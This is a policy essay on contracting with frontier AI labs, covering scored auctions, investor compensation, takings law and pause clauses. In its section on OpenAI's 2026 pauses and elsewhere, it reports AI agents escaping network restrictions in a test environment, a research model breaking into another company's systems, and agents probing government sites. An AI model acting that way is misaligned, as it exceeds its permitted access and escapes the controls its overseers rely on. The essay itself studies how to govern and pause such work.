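A contractor would gain as much from raising its index from 25 to 90 per cent as from increasing its discount by almost 22 percentage points. The average winning discount had been about 22 per cent, so a careless contractor would have needed to offer roughly twice the usual discount to beat a careful one.

Contractors met about 25 per cent of the audited standards before the announcement. That share rose to more than 80 per cent before Acea held its first scored auction, and later to about 90 per cent. For worksite safety, the share rose from 31 per cent to 75 per cent after the announcement and eventually to 96 per cent. Contractors improved most on the items with the most weight in the index, which suggests they were responding to the score and not merely to being watched.

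Andreyanov and colleagues found no clear lasting increase in what Acea paid. Blackouts became rarer and shorter than at comparable utilities, while Acea's water service, which was outside the scheme, did not improve. So the contractors do not seem to have met the audited standards by neglecting the rest of their work.

Acea used the scored auctions for only about a year, from mid-2010 to mid-2011. It dropped them because contractors complained and its own lawyers disagreed about whether the auctions were legal. Contractors continued to meet about 90 per cent of the standards for years afterwards. The prospect of future work therefore seems to have started the improvement, but the improvement may have lasted because contractors had already paid for better equipment and Acea's inspectors had gained the power to suspend work if they found major problems.

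The study is less convincing on deaths. Andreyanov and colleagues estimate that the reform prevented between 0.54 and 0.82 deaths a year, using an engineers' rule of thumb that links small lapses to fatal accidents. But their search of local newspapers found only four deaths on Acea's jobs in 15 years, or about 0.27 a year. Unless the newspapers missed most of the deaths, the reform cannot have prevented that many. The study is good evidence that contractors will take precautions that an inspector can check, but it provides little evidence about rare disasters.

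### Do official ratings tell contractors apart?

US agencies also rate their contractors, but the ratings distinguish between them much less sharply. HigherGov (2023), a company that sells data on government contracts, reports that fewer than 2 per cent of contractors received either of the two lowest ratings in any year since 2015. In many areas, more than half of the ratings were "satisfactory". Most contractors may be adequate, but officials choosing between them learn little from such ratings.

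Agencies have also left many contracts unrated. GAO (2009) estimated that only 31 per cent of the contracts that needed an assessment in fiscal year 2007 had one, and put the share at 29 per cent for NASA and 22 per cent for the Energy Department. Federal News Network has since reported on a survey in which respondents said that many agencies still rated contractors late or not at all.

*Congress Eyes ‘Negative-Only’ Evaluation System for DOD Contractor Performance* (Edwards, 2025) reports that the House and Senate versions of the 2026 defence bill would have replaced the Defense Department's subjective ratings with a record of negative events only. The change would have saved officials a lot of paperwork, but in an AI project it could discourage self-reporting, because a lab that disclosed an incident might end up with a worse record than one that hid it.

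Many AI labs have little history of government work to rate. The defence act for 2026 requires the department to allow references from commercial contracts, or other methods of evaluation where a requirement has little or no precedent, according to Crowell & Moring's *The FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. Acea used a simpler method, giving any company with fewer than seven recent audits the average index of the bidders in that auction, so newcomers started at no great disadvantage.

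### Would the threat work on a frontier lab?

Acea awarded hundreds of contracts, so it could easily give the next one to another firm. Replacing a lab would be harder for a public AI project, which might have one very large contract and only two or three labs capable of doing the work. Suppose the lab's future fees are worth $720 million, and the buyer has a 20 per cent chance of discovering a shortcut and would then replace the lab only 10 per cent of the time. The expected loss is $14.4 million, which is too small to deter a shortcut worth $40 million to the lab. NASA's patience with Boeing over Starliner suggests that 10 per cent may not be too low an estimate.

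The buyer could make the operator easier to replace. A new operator could take over Los Alamos because the government owned the site and most of the staff stayed. An AI project could likewise own the computers, code and models, and hire key researchers on terms that let them move to the next operator. Some researchers would probably still prefer to return to the company that sent them, especially if they owned shares in it.

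Governments could also share their records on contractors. *Should I Share or Should I Not?*, by Albano, Ferrarese and colleagues, studies blacklists of contractors that have performed badly. If agencies share a blacklist, a company that fails one agency loses the chance to work for any of them, which makes the punishment much larger. The members of an international AI project could do the same, but they would all lose one of the few labs they could hire, so the lab might doubt that they would blacklist it.

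Even a believable threat to withhold future work may be too small to deter a lab. A frontier lab that earns billions of dollars from its own products has little reason to worry about losing $80 million a year. If customers cared about the results of the project's safety audits, publishing them could deter the lab more than losing the fee would.

### Access as the prize

A place in the project could be worth more to the lab than a fee. The Forethought proposal would stop comparable training elsewhere, so a lab that lost its place could no longer work on the most advanced models. Suppose the place is worth $2 billion a year to the lab in knowledge, reputation and the ability to attract staff. Even if there were a 50% chance each year that the place would lose its value, exclusion would cost the lab about $1.6 billion.

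The buyer could also make smaller threats that it would be more willing to carry out. It could hire two labs and, every six months, move a tenth of the project's computing or some of its special data to the lab with the better audited safety record. The buyer could then penalize a lab without losing it as a supplier. This would be closer to Acea's regular stream of contracts than to the single decision at Los Alamos.

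However, a larger prize gives the lab more reason to hide failures, as a pass-or-fail gate on the fee does. Extra computing power could also help the lab build a more dangerous model, so the buyer might reserve it for safety research.

The prospect of future work can also discourage caution if a lab expects that reporting a danger will end the project. The buyer could add any paused months to the end of the contract and judge the lab on how promptly it reported the problem. That would protect a lab that pauses, but a lab with good reason to abandon the project would still lose the later work it had hoped for.

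## Could contract fees compensate an AI lab's investors?

A contract's incentives can work only if the lab's owners accept the contract, and the fees in the example contract are small compared with a frontier lab's other revenue. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fortune's report on its November securities filing. The example contract's $80 million fee equals about ten hours of that revenue. DuPont could work for one dollar partly because it kept selling nylon, but a public project might ask a lab to stop building the models its business depends on.

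### What would investors lose?

The answer depends heavily on whether investors' loss is measured by revenue, profit or market value. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue comes to $68 billion a year, but this overstates the loss because a company that stopped selling would also save much of the cost of serving its customers. Measured by operating profit, investors would lose nothing, since Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the quarter. (Its net loss was $23.3 billion, but most of this was an accounting charge on convertible notes.) But investors accept losses now because they expect large profits later, and Anthropic's revenue had been only $1.4 billion a year earlier.

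Market value is the best of the three measures because it reflects what investors will pay for all the profits they expect, after allowing for delay and risk. But it is unstable. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November at $83 each, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026). That "fully diluted" value includes shares the company may have to issue later. *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026) gives a lower value at a higher price of $97, apparently because it counts fewer shares. By early December the price had reached $119.68, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026). A government that promised to pay the fully diluted market value would have owed roughly $660 billion more in December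 than at the offer price two weeks before.

*OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that OpenAI's value rose from $852 billion in March 2026 to $1.25 trillion in November. That is 25 times its annualised revenue of $50 billion. Professional investors disagree about whether such prices make sense. One Anthropic shareholder reportedly suggested a valuation closer to $1 trillion, and an investment manager called the opening price "too rich for our tastes" (Krudy, 2026, *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*). Prices also depend on what investors expect the government to do. If they expected generous compensation, they would pay more for the shares, and the compensation would rise with the price.

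Anthropic and OpenAI have also committed to large future spending. Anthropic's filing disclosed about $895 billion of commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. Deutscher cites a July report that put OpenAI's chip and data-centre commitments above $665 billion. Based on the number of shares announced in Anthropic (2026), Anthropic's share sale raised about $93.5 billion, roughly a tenth of its commitments. Cirrone and Chu (2026), in *Anthropic’s $1.3 trillion debut buys time to pay down future AI bills*, note that the company cannot cancel some of its largest deals.

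A lab that gave up its commercial income would still owe payments on its computing contracts. A project could take over those contracts, relieving the lab of its largest bills and gaining chips the project needs anyway. This would also help with safety, because a lab with large fixed bills has a strong reason to keep releasing products and can less easily afford to stop.

### How far would a fee go?

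US law limits the fee on a cost-plus-fixed-fee contract to 15 per cent of estimated cost for experimental, developmental or research work, and to 10 per cent for most other work. The fixed fee on the example contract could therefore be up to $150 million. The limits do not apply to incentive fees, award fees or fixed prices, though a US agency would still have to justify the amount. They also do not apply to "other transactions", which are agreements outside the normal purchasing rules, or to contracts signed by an international body.

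Suppose a lab's investors wanted a yearly return of 10 per cent on the company's market value, and all of it had to come from fixed fees at the legal maximum.

| Company and valuation | Yearly return of 10 per cent | Contract work needed each year |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, March 2026: $852 billion | $85 billion | $568 billion |
| OpenAI, November 2026: $1,250 billion | $125 billion | $833 billion |
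| Anthropic, offer price: $1,500 billion | $150 billion | $1,000 billion |

The US government has recently spent around $750 billion a year on all contracts, so fixed fees could not plausibly replace the value of even one of these companies. The table's figures also depend on the fees continuing forever. To repay $1,250 billion over five years at 10 per cent interest, OpenAI would need about $330 billion a year in fees, which would require $2.2 trillion a year of contract work.

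These figures assume that the investors lose everything, which is unlikely. If OpenAI kept four-fifths of its value by selling existing products, it would need $25 billion a year in fees, or $167 billion of work at a 15 per cent fee. That is still a lot, but Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade if current trends continue, and a 15 per cent fee on that run would be $150 billion. But the project would probably buy most of the chips itself, so the lab would earn its fee only on the remaining spending.

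An agency could avoid the limits by choosing another contract type, but a fee that rises with the size of the project creates a safety problem at any percentage. The lab would earn more by persuading the buyer to pay for a larger training run, and larger runs generally produce more capable models. The buyer could prevent this by setting the fee at a fixed sum, regardless of how much computing the project uses.

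### Other ways to pay investors

A project could buy the lab outright, give its investors shares in the project, cap their returns, offer a prize or let the lab keep selling its own products. If the work slowed down, investors would lose far more under some of these options than others. The table assumes that the first four are each worth $1,250 billion to investors if the project finishes on time, and that investors discount later payments by 10 per cent a year.

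| Arrangement | Investors' loss from a one-year delay | Investors' loss if the work stops for good |
|---|---|---|
| Cash buyout at the start | None | None |
| Shares in the project | $114 billion | Up to $1,250 billion |
| Capped return that grows 10 per cent a year | None, if the project can still pay it | Up to $1,250 billion |
| Prize for finishing the model | $114 billion | $1,250 billion |
| Continued commercial sales | None, if the delay does not affect existing products | None, on the same condition |

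A **buyout** is the best of these options for encouraging caution, because the former owners would no longer lose money if the company was cautious. It might also cost less than paying fees forever. A government that borrowed $1,250 billion at 4 per cent would pay $50 billion a year in interest, compared with the $125 billion in fees that investors would want. The real saving would be smaller, because taxpayers would take over the risk that the company was worth much less than its price. They would also take on its spending commitments. Researchers who had just sold their shares might retire, and a government that needed to recover its money might be as impatient as the investors it replaced.

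**Shares in the project** give investors a reason to care whether the finished model works well, but they also make every delay expensive. A **capped return** keeps some of that incentive but makes gambles less attractive. Suppose a cautious plan would certainly earn investors $1.2 trillion, while a reckless one has a 30 per cent chance of earning $5 trillion and otherwise earns nothing. The reckless plan would earn $1.5 trillion on average, so investors who cared only about average returns would prefer it. A $2 trillion cap would reduce that average to $0.6 trillion, below the cautious plan's $1.2 trillion. OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their money in 2019, but replaced the caps with ordinary shares when it reorganised in 2025.

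A **prize** for an advanced model would have the same fault as a milestone tied to a capability score, on a far larger scale. Smaller prizes for safety work make more sense. A project might offer $1 billion for a shutdown system that outside experts cannot defeat, and open the competition to every lab. Such a prize would pay for useful work, but it would do little to compensate investors because they could not count on their lab winning.

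**Continued commercial sales** would cost the public least, because the lab would keep its customers and could accept an ordinary fee. The lab might gain from a pause, because the project's new model would compete with its older ones. But it would want its best staff to work on its own products, and might use what it learned in the project to improve them.

### Equity in an international project

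Under Forethought's proposal, the United States would hold 52 per cent of the equity, the other founding members would hold 15 per cent, and 10 per cent would be reserved for countries that agree not to train frontier models. Other members, including companies, could buy the remaining 23 per cent in stages. Companies would receive a share of the profits but no votes, so investors who wanted faster progress could not outvote governments that wanted to wait. The offer to companies is meant partly to make the plan more acceptable to the private sector.

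Companies would have to pay for this equity, so it is an investment opportunity rather than compensation. The project could instead exchange shares for the labs themselves. OpenAI at its November valuation and Anthropic at its offer price were together worth $2.75 trillion. For 23 per cent of the project to be worth that much, the whole project would have to be worth about $12 trillion. The exchange would use the entire 23 per cent, leaving none of it for other companies or for raising cash.

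The labs might lose less than these figures suggest. The draft treaty would let companies train models below a threshold of 10^27 computing operations, and larger ones with the project's approval if inspectors can verify that the models could not meaningfully automate AI research. A lab could keep improving some commercial products under these rules. But the threshold can change, so investors could not be sure how long that business would last.

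Intelsat, the satellite organisation on which Forethought based its plan, also had to deal with established companies. The US government feared that the telephone company AT&T would build a satellite monopoly. According to Forethought's history, Congress created COMSAT in 1962 to lead the American effort, and half the shares went to telecommunications carriers and half to the general public. The share offering raised $200 million (about $2 billion today), and investors wanted more shares than were available. The carriers therefore gained a stake in the new industry without the government buying them out. COMSAT later lost its role as Intelsat's manager when the members renegotiated the agreement, and a lab offered similar terms would want to know what would happen to its investment if its own agreement were renegotiated.

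### Leaving the labs in private hands

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes leaving AGI development to one or more private companies, which would largely avoid the need for compensation. People, funds and governments around the world could buy shares in these companies. The host government would promise not to nationalise them or impose confiscatory taxes, and could strengthen those promises through laws and treaties. It would still regulate the companies, and could halt work on more advanced models until they met safety standards.

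Bostrom argues that this plan is more realistic than a state project because it suits the people who run, staff and fund AI companies, and doesn't need massive public funding. Wide ownership would also give influential people in many countries a reason to defend the companies' property rights. Rival governments might race less urgently if they could share in the profits.

The plan protects investors from seizure but not from a safety shutdown. That seems fair, because anyone who buys shares knows that the government may order a shutdown and can offer less for them. But the influential shareholders who would resist nationalisation would also lose money in a long shutdown, and might resist that just as hard. Bostrom would probably reply that AGI could affect shareholders in ways that matter more to them than profit. This is plausible for a catastrophe that would harm everyone, but a shareholder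 who thinks the danger is exaggerated would still want the company to continue.

Bostrom also warned that public companies face activist investors and might struggle to explain to the stock market why they gave up billions of dollars for ethical reasons. He suggested giving some shares more votes than others, so that founders or governments could keep control while outsiders shared the profits. He took no position on whether there should be one company or several, but noted that a leading company has less room to pause when careless rivals are close behind.

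### Deals in which the labs pay

Some recent proposals would move money from AI companies to the public. In mid-2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly discussed giving the US government 5 per cent of the company. He wanted every leading American AI developer to give the same share to a fund like Alaska's, which pays residents a yearly dividend from oil wealth. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company* valued OpenAI's contribution at $42.6 billion based on the March valuation, and it would be $62.5 billion at the November valuation. The talks were preliminary, and the plan might need an act of Congress. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill seeking 50 per cent of the voting shares of American AI companies.

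Such a stake would let the public share in the industry's gains, but it would give the government a financial interest in the companies it regulates. If a safety order cut OpenAI's value by 10 per cent, a 5 per cent stake would lose about $6 billion. Voters who received a dividend from the fund might also object to the order. Sanders's plan would give the public much more control, but the government would have ten times as much money at risk.

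Companies also sometimes help a government project for little immediate reward. President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025 to speed up scientific research by combining AI with the Energy Department's data, supercomputers and laboratories. The next month the department announced agreements with 24 organisations, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The order provides for cooperative research agreements with companies and for department rules on who may own and sell the results. A lab can afford to supply its models cheaply on these terms because it keeps its commercial business and may gain a large customer. It would have much less reason to do so if the project owned the models and restricted the lab's sales.

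### When would US law require compensation?

If a lab signs a contract voluntarily, the government owes it only what the contract promises. The lab's owners cannot later claim compensation for business they agreed to give up.

The government would have to pay if it seized the lab's property. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids taking private property for public use without "just compensation", which courts usually define as fair market value. The rule covers more than land. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property under the clause, and in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) it applied the clause to a government claim on farmers' raisins. A government that took a lab's data centres or the files containing its models would therefore probably owe a very large sum. The lab would surely also cite *Kimball Laundry v. United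 States* (1949). The Army had taken over a laundry during the Second World War, and the Court allowed the owner to claim for the lost value of its customer routes as well as for the building and machines.

A ban on training frontier models is different, because the government would take nothing for itself. Courts usually weigh the economic damage, the owner's reasonable expectations and the character of the government's action, following *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978). Owners often lose such cases. In *Andrus v. Allard* (1979), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on selling objects made with eagle feathers, even those that traders had acquired legally. A lab that could still sell its older models would probably have a weak claim, particularly if its leaders had warned for years that the technology might need strict regulation. But no court has decided a case about a ban on the main business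 of a trillion-dollar company. In an international project, the laws of other member countries and treaties protecting foreign investors could also matter.

### Should the public pay more than the law requires?

Supporters of full compensation can appeal to fairness. Investors paid to develop a technology that the public now wants to control, and it seems wrong to make a small group bear the cost of protecting everyone. These investors include pension savers and employees who accepted shares as part of their pay. If those employees felt cheated, they might refuse to work for the project, and few other people have the skills to replace them.

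Compensation may be more useful for winning political approval for the project than for getting a lab to sign. Suppose a ban on frontier training outside the project would reduce a lab's value from $1,250 billion to $900 billion. Once the ban was certain, the lab would accept any contract that left it worth more than $900 billion, so an ordinary fee might be enough. Before then, its owners would have $350 billion at stake and could spend a great deal on lobbying against the ban.

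Opponents can reply that much of a lab's market value comes from risks it imposes on other people. Suppose a lab's work carried a 1 per cent chance each year of causing $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm would be $100 billion a year, or four-fifths of the $125 billion return that investors would want on $1,250 billion. As Shavell's argument implies, the lab could never pay for such a disaster, so its share price doesn't reflect most of the expected harm. Compensating investors in full would pay them for profits they could expect only because others bore the risk.

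A promise of compensation could also encourage dangerous investment. Suppose a model would cost $10 billion to build and be worth $16 billion if the government allowed it. With an even chance of a ban, its average value would be $8 billion, so a lab would not build it. If the government promised to refund the cost after a ban, the average would rise to $13 billion and the lab would go ahead. A surprise payment could not affect investments already made, but governments would probably debate a project of this size for months or years, giving investors time to respond.

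The case against full compensation is stronger, because investors bought their shares knowing that governments might restrict frontier AI. Guaranteeing a market price would also protect them from ordinary commercial failure, a protection no other industry can expect. A project could pay a fair price for the computers, models and staff time it uses, take over the computing contracts it needs, and let the lab keep selling products that do not threaten safety. If legislators still had to offer more to pass the law, a fixed payment at the start would be safer than shares or a prize, because it would give investors no further reason to hurry the work.

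## Which arrangement would reward a frontier lab for pausing?

Suppose the lab in the example contract finds signs of a dangerous ability and stops work for three months. Earlier examples assumed that a paused lab keeps spending $50 million a month. If it switches off some chips and lends out some staff, it might spend only $30 million a month, so the pause would add $90 million to the cost of the work. The last column shows what happens if the buyer orders the stop and then fully adjusts the contract's costs and dates.

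| Contract | Lab's profit without a pause | After the pause, with no adjustment | After the pause, with full adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed price | $100 million | $10 million | $100 million |
| Fixed fee | $80 million | $80 million | $80 million |
| Incentive fee | $80 million | $62 million | $80 million |
| Incentive fee with a lateness penalty of $10 million a month | $80 million | $32 million | $80 million |
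| Award fee | $20–120 million, by judgment | $20–120 million, by judgment | $20–120 million, by judgment |
| Nominal fee | $1 | $1 | $1 |

The incentive fee falls by 20 per cent of the extra $90 million under the share ratio, and by another $30 million under the lateness penalty. The fixed-fee lab also loses, because it earns its $80 million over 23 months instead of 20. If its staff could have earned it $4 million a month on other work, the pause costs it $12 million.

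### Stop-work orders

US agencies already have a way to make the adjustment in the last column. The standard stop-work clause lets the buyer halt all or part of a contract for up to 90 days, or longer if both sides agree, while the contractor keeps its costs down. If work resumes, the buyer adjusts the price and the delivery dates, provided the contractor files a claim within 30 days after the stoppage ends. Under a cost-reimbursement contract, the buyer can also adjust the estimated cost and the fee.

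If work never resumes, the government normally pays for the work done and the cost of closing down, but not the profit the contractor expected on the remaining work. A lab on a fixed-fee contract that stopped for good after 15 months would have earned about $60 million of its fee and would lose the other $20 million.

The order also has to come from the buyer, but the lab will usually learn of a danger first. A lab that stops on its own initiative has no right to an adjustment under this clause. To get one, it would have to persuade an official to issue an order, perhaps while training continued, and then negotiate the amount.

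Even a full adjustment only leaves the lab no worse off for pausing. If it earns the same whether it stops or continues, other stakes could decide the matter, such as a manager's reputation or the lab's position against a rival. A cash bonus for stopping would give the lab a reason to pause, but it would also pay for false alarms. It seems better to reward useful work the lab does during the pause.

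### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI's experience suggests that a contract would have to cover action a lab takes before it has confirmed that a model meets a risk threshold. In August, OpenAI acted before it was sure whether Astra met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The company ran several more weeks of tests before concluding, in *Path to Astra*, that the model did. A contract that paid only for confirmed thresholds would have left the lab to bear the cost of those weeks.

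The September pause followed a smaller incident. On 20 September, an AI agent in a closed test environment got around the network restrictions and reached an outside chatbot, according to the Chinese newspaper 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later. The company later wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it had stopped training and evaluating its latest models until 1 October. It decided to start a new training run with more safeguards instead of resuming the affected one.

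Discarding a run can cost more than standing idle. If the lab in the example had to repeat one month of training at $50 million, its remaining $10 million profit under the fixed-price contract would become a $40 million loss.

ChatGPT and OpenAI's paid service for developers kept running in September, so the company still had income. A lab that worked mainly for a public project would depend much more on its contract. Even so, The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) quotes OpenAI's leaders as writing that the pause came "at a real competitive cost". The pause probably had benefits too. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that more researchers would have left without the August pause. A lab with worried staff may therefore need less payment to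 pause than its lost time suggests.

OpenAI expects to pause again as new problems emerge, according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026). A project should plan and budget for pauses as a normal part of the work.

### What the Pentagon pays AI labs for

The US Department of Defense already has large agreements with frontier labs. In July 2025, its AI office (CDAO, 2025) announced awards of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to develop AI agents for military work. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* describes more than 400 pages of contract documents that the news site obtained through a lawsuit.

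The companies agreed to build prototype AI tools for uses ranging from combat to logistics. They also agreed to brief officials on how their models perform and where the technology is heading, teach seminars, take part in simulated crises and forecast the risks of upcoming models. In return, they could receive military test data and briefings on the department's plans.

The department is buying prototypes and advice. The deliverables The Intercept describes do not include training a new frontier model or being ready to stop one. The government redacted the deliverables it added later and the whole "System Oversight" section of a February 2026 OpenAI amendment, so the redacted text could include some right to halt work.

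The risk forecasts come closest to paid safety work. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer and now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects that a company has a conflict of interest when it reports on the risks of its own products. She is right about the conflict, but the buyer still needs the lab's knowledge, so the buyer should pay for the forecasts and have someone else check them.

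Government customers can also punish a lab outside the contract. Anthropic refused to sign a follow-up deal that lacked bans on domestic spying and autonomous weapons, and the Defense Secretary then designated the company a supply-chain risk. One federal court struck down one version of that designation, and another upheld a second version. The dispute was about how the military could use a finished model, but a lab that paused development against a buyer's wishes might fear similar treatment. A pause clause should forbid the buyer from counting a justified pause against the lab in any other purchase.

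### Building a pause clause

The fixed-fee version of the example contract is a good starting point because a pause does not reduce its fee, but the parties first have to agree on what would trigger a pause. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, November 2026) proposes limits on how capable AI may become relative to people, which could serve as the trigger. Labs would have to prove that their safeguards are adequate before passing each limit. The paper suggests measuring capability by perplexity, which is how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training. Researchers often quote the logarithm of perplexity, called loss, which falls as models improve. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, and OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems at a loss of about 0.76.

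Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic that loss is an excellent research tool but has drawbacks as a limit. One is that it does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of capability. Labs also measure loss on their own private code, so their figures are not comparable. A buyer could make them comparable by testing every model on the same secret text, but the figures would still not reflect reinforcement learning. Both of OpenAI's pauses followed evidence about what its models could do or had done with tools, which a limit on loss alone would probably have missed.

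The contract should therefore use loss only as an early warning. Other triggers could include results on dangerous-capability tests, an escape from a test environment, or behaviour that nobody can explain. If the lab cannot rule out a dangerous ability, that should be enough to stop.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes rules for who may halt training in a project under direct US government control. Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run through a single contact person, whom the project would keep away from the model in case it learned to manipulate people. Staff would have to justify the halt to internal compliance and risk teams within about an hour. Longer pauses would need approval from more senior people, and a board of technical experts would have the final say. Toyota similarly lets any production-line worker stop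 the line.

These rules are sensible because short pauses cost little. At $30 million a month, a one-hour pause costs about $41,000, so a hundred mistaken ones would cost about $4 million. Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that someone could use this power for sabotage, and offers a weaker version in which staff request a pause and another team quickly reviews the request. OpenAI has a related rule for automated alerts, under which its teams are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false.

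Hastings-Woodhouse does not say how the government would pay a contractor during a pause. An engineer may hesitate to use the right to stop if their employer would lose $30 million a month during the pause. The buyer should therefore cover the lab's standing costs (the staff, chips and data centres that the parties listed in advance), up to $30 million a month. It should also pay to repeat any training the lab has to discard.

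The contract should also protect the lab's fee. If the buyer keeps paying $4 million a month during a three-month pause, the lab receives an extra $12 million, which makes up for the other work its staff could have done. The contract should extend every deadline by the length of the pause plus the time needed to restart safely. If it also has a target cost, the target should rise by $90 million.

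So far the clause only compensates the lab for its costs. To reward the lab for pausing, the clause could also pay it $6 million for complete evidence on whether it is safe to restart. The lab should receive the same amount if the evidence points towards stopping for good, because otherwise it would have a reason to slant the evidence. OpenAI has begun to require something similar of itself. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that structured safety documentation should come before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It treats a full safety case, a structured argument from evidence that a system is safe, as something to work towards.

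Hastings-Woodhouse would require a safety case before restarting, but accepts that nobody may be able to make a convincing one for a much more capable model. A pause could then become permanent. Under the contract, the lab should still receive the rest of its fee in that case. Otherwise, it will press for a restart as the months pass.

Finally, somebody independent has to confirm the trigger and check the evidence. Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to its internal risk teams', according to *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Reuters reported that six companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of December 2026 under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Both schemes could give people the right experience. But an auditor whom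 the lab hires may want to keep the lab as a client, so the project's safety office should choose and pay its own auditors. Their pay should not depend on whether training restarts.

### Testing the clause

Suppose the independent experts have two weeks to confirm or reject a trigger, and the buyer pays the extra fee only if they confirm it. The lab's position compared with carrying on as normal would be:

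| What the lab does | Gain or loss |
|---|---|
| Stops for three months after experts confirm the trigger | Gains $6 million |
| Stops for two weeks until experts reject the trigger | Loses $2 million |
| Hides the trigger and is never caught | $0 |

**False alarms** are the easiest problem to quantify. On these terms, the lab expects to gain from stopping only if it thinks the chance of confirmation is above 25 per cent (0.25 × 6 = 0.75 × 2). That threshold is far too high. If ignoring a real trigger would cause $1 billion of expected harm, the buyer would want the lab to stop whenever the chance was above about 2 per cent, even after paying for every pause. The buyer should therefore pay the extra fee for honest false alarms too. Each two-week false alarm would then cost it about $17 million.

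**Deliberate delay** becomes more tempting once the lab loses nothing from false alarms. A lab that was behind schedule could call a stop to get its deadlines moved. It could also rent out the idle chips while the buyer paid for them. At, say, $20 million a month, a three-month pause would bring in $60 million. The buyer should deduct such income from the standing costs and move only the deadlines that the pause affected. Cutting the monthly fee as the pause went on would push the lab to declare the model safe too early, so it would be better to let the experts decide when the evidence is complete.

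Hiding the trigger would save the lab $48 million under the incentive fee and lateness penalty, but under the pause clause the lab earns $6 million more by reporting it, even if nobody would ever have found out. The buyer therefore no longer has to rely on a discount for self-reporting. However, a lab has more at stake than the contract. If news of a pause reduced OpenAI's $1.25 trillion value by just 0.01 per cent, its investors would lose $125 million. Inspectors would therefore still need their own access to test results, and employees would still need protection when they report a danger.

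**Rivals who keep developing** are the hardest problem, because the clause covers only the companies that sign it. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist, signed the statement "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to slow AI development deliberately. Experts say no company can credibly slow down alone, because it would risk losing ground to less careful competitors (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

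By September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thought that no lab could responsibly keep scaling at maximum speed "for much longer" (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). Altman discussed a voluntary pause coordinated with rivals at a staff meeting that month, though *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) noted that agreement might be difficult. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a model of this difficulty by the economists Fudenberg and Koh, in which two firms race while sharing the risk of a disaster. The firms race forever if the risk is low but not if it is high. Pacing is harder to sustain when each firm can hide what its models can do.

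A project that hired two labs could stop both when either reached a trigger, so that neither gained on the other. It could also let each see the other's test results. But a fee can't stop companies outside the project from gaining on a paused lab. If a three-month lead were worth $500 million to the lab, the $6 million reward for pausing would hardly matter. The think tank IFP says a good pacing policy must not systematically disadvantage more cautious companies. In practice, this requires rules that cover every company.

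### Stopping or slowing down

A project can slow down instead of stopping completely. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a lab that, at full speed, uses 50 per cent of its computing for capability research, 5 per cent for safety research and 45 per cent for customers. In the model, halving the computing used for capability research slows that research to about 71 per cent of full speed, because it also depends on other things. If a project moved half of its capability-research chips to safety work, three months of capability research would take a little over four months. The delay would be about five weeks, compared with 13 weeks for a three-month stop.

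Gan separates the danger that builds up with every month a capable model is in use from the danger that comes with each further step in capability. Slowing down gives safety research more time before the next step, but it also adds months of exposure to the current model. A pause is therefore worth more if the lab also stops using the dangerous model internally, and the pause clause should require this. OpenAI took this step with the research model that broke into another company's systems in July 2026, which it deactivated and encrypted.

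The main question in the model is whether extra safety computing should come from customers or capability research. Gan assumes a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe at full speed. Taking computing from customers, and spending more of it on safety early, lowers this to 51 per cent. A starting chance of 25 per cent falls to 14 per cent. Customers give up the equivalent of about two months of service. Allowing cuts to capability research as well improves the result by less than one percentage point.

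That result, which taken alone would make pausing look almost pointless, depends on customers having a lot of computing to give up. Gan finds that capability research becomes the cheaper source of computing for safety when it uses more than about 64 per cent of a lab's computing, and cites one frontier lab's accounts, in which at least 73 per cent of spending on computing went to things other than paying customers. A public project might have no paying customers until its model was finished, so its safety computing would have to come from research.

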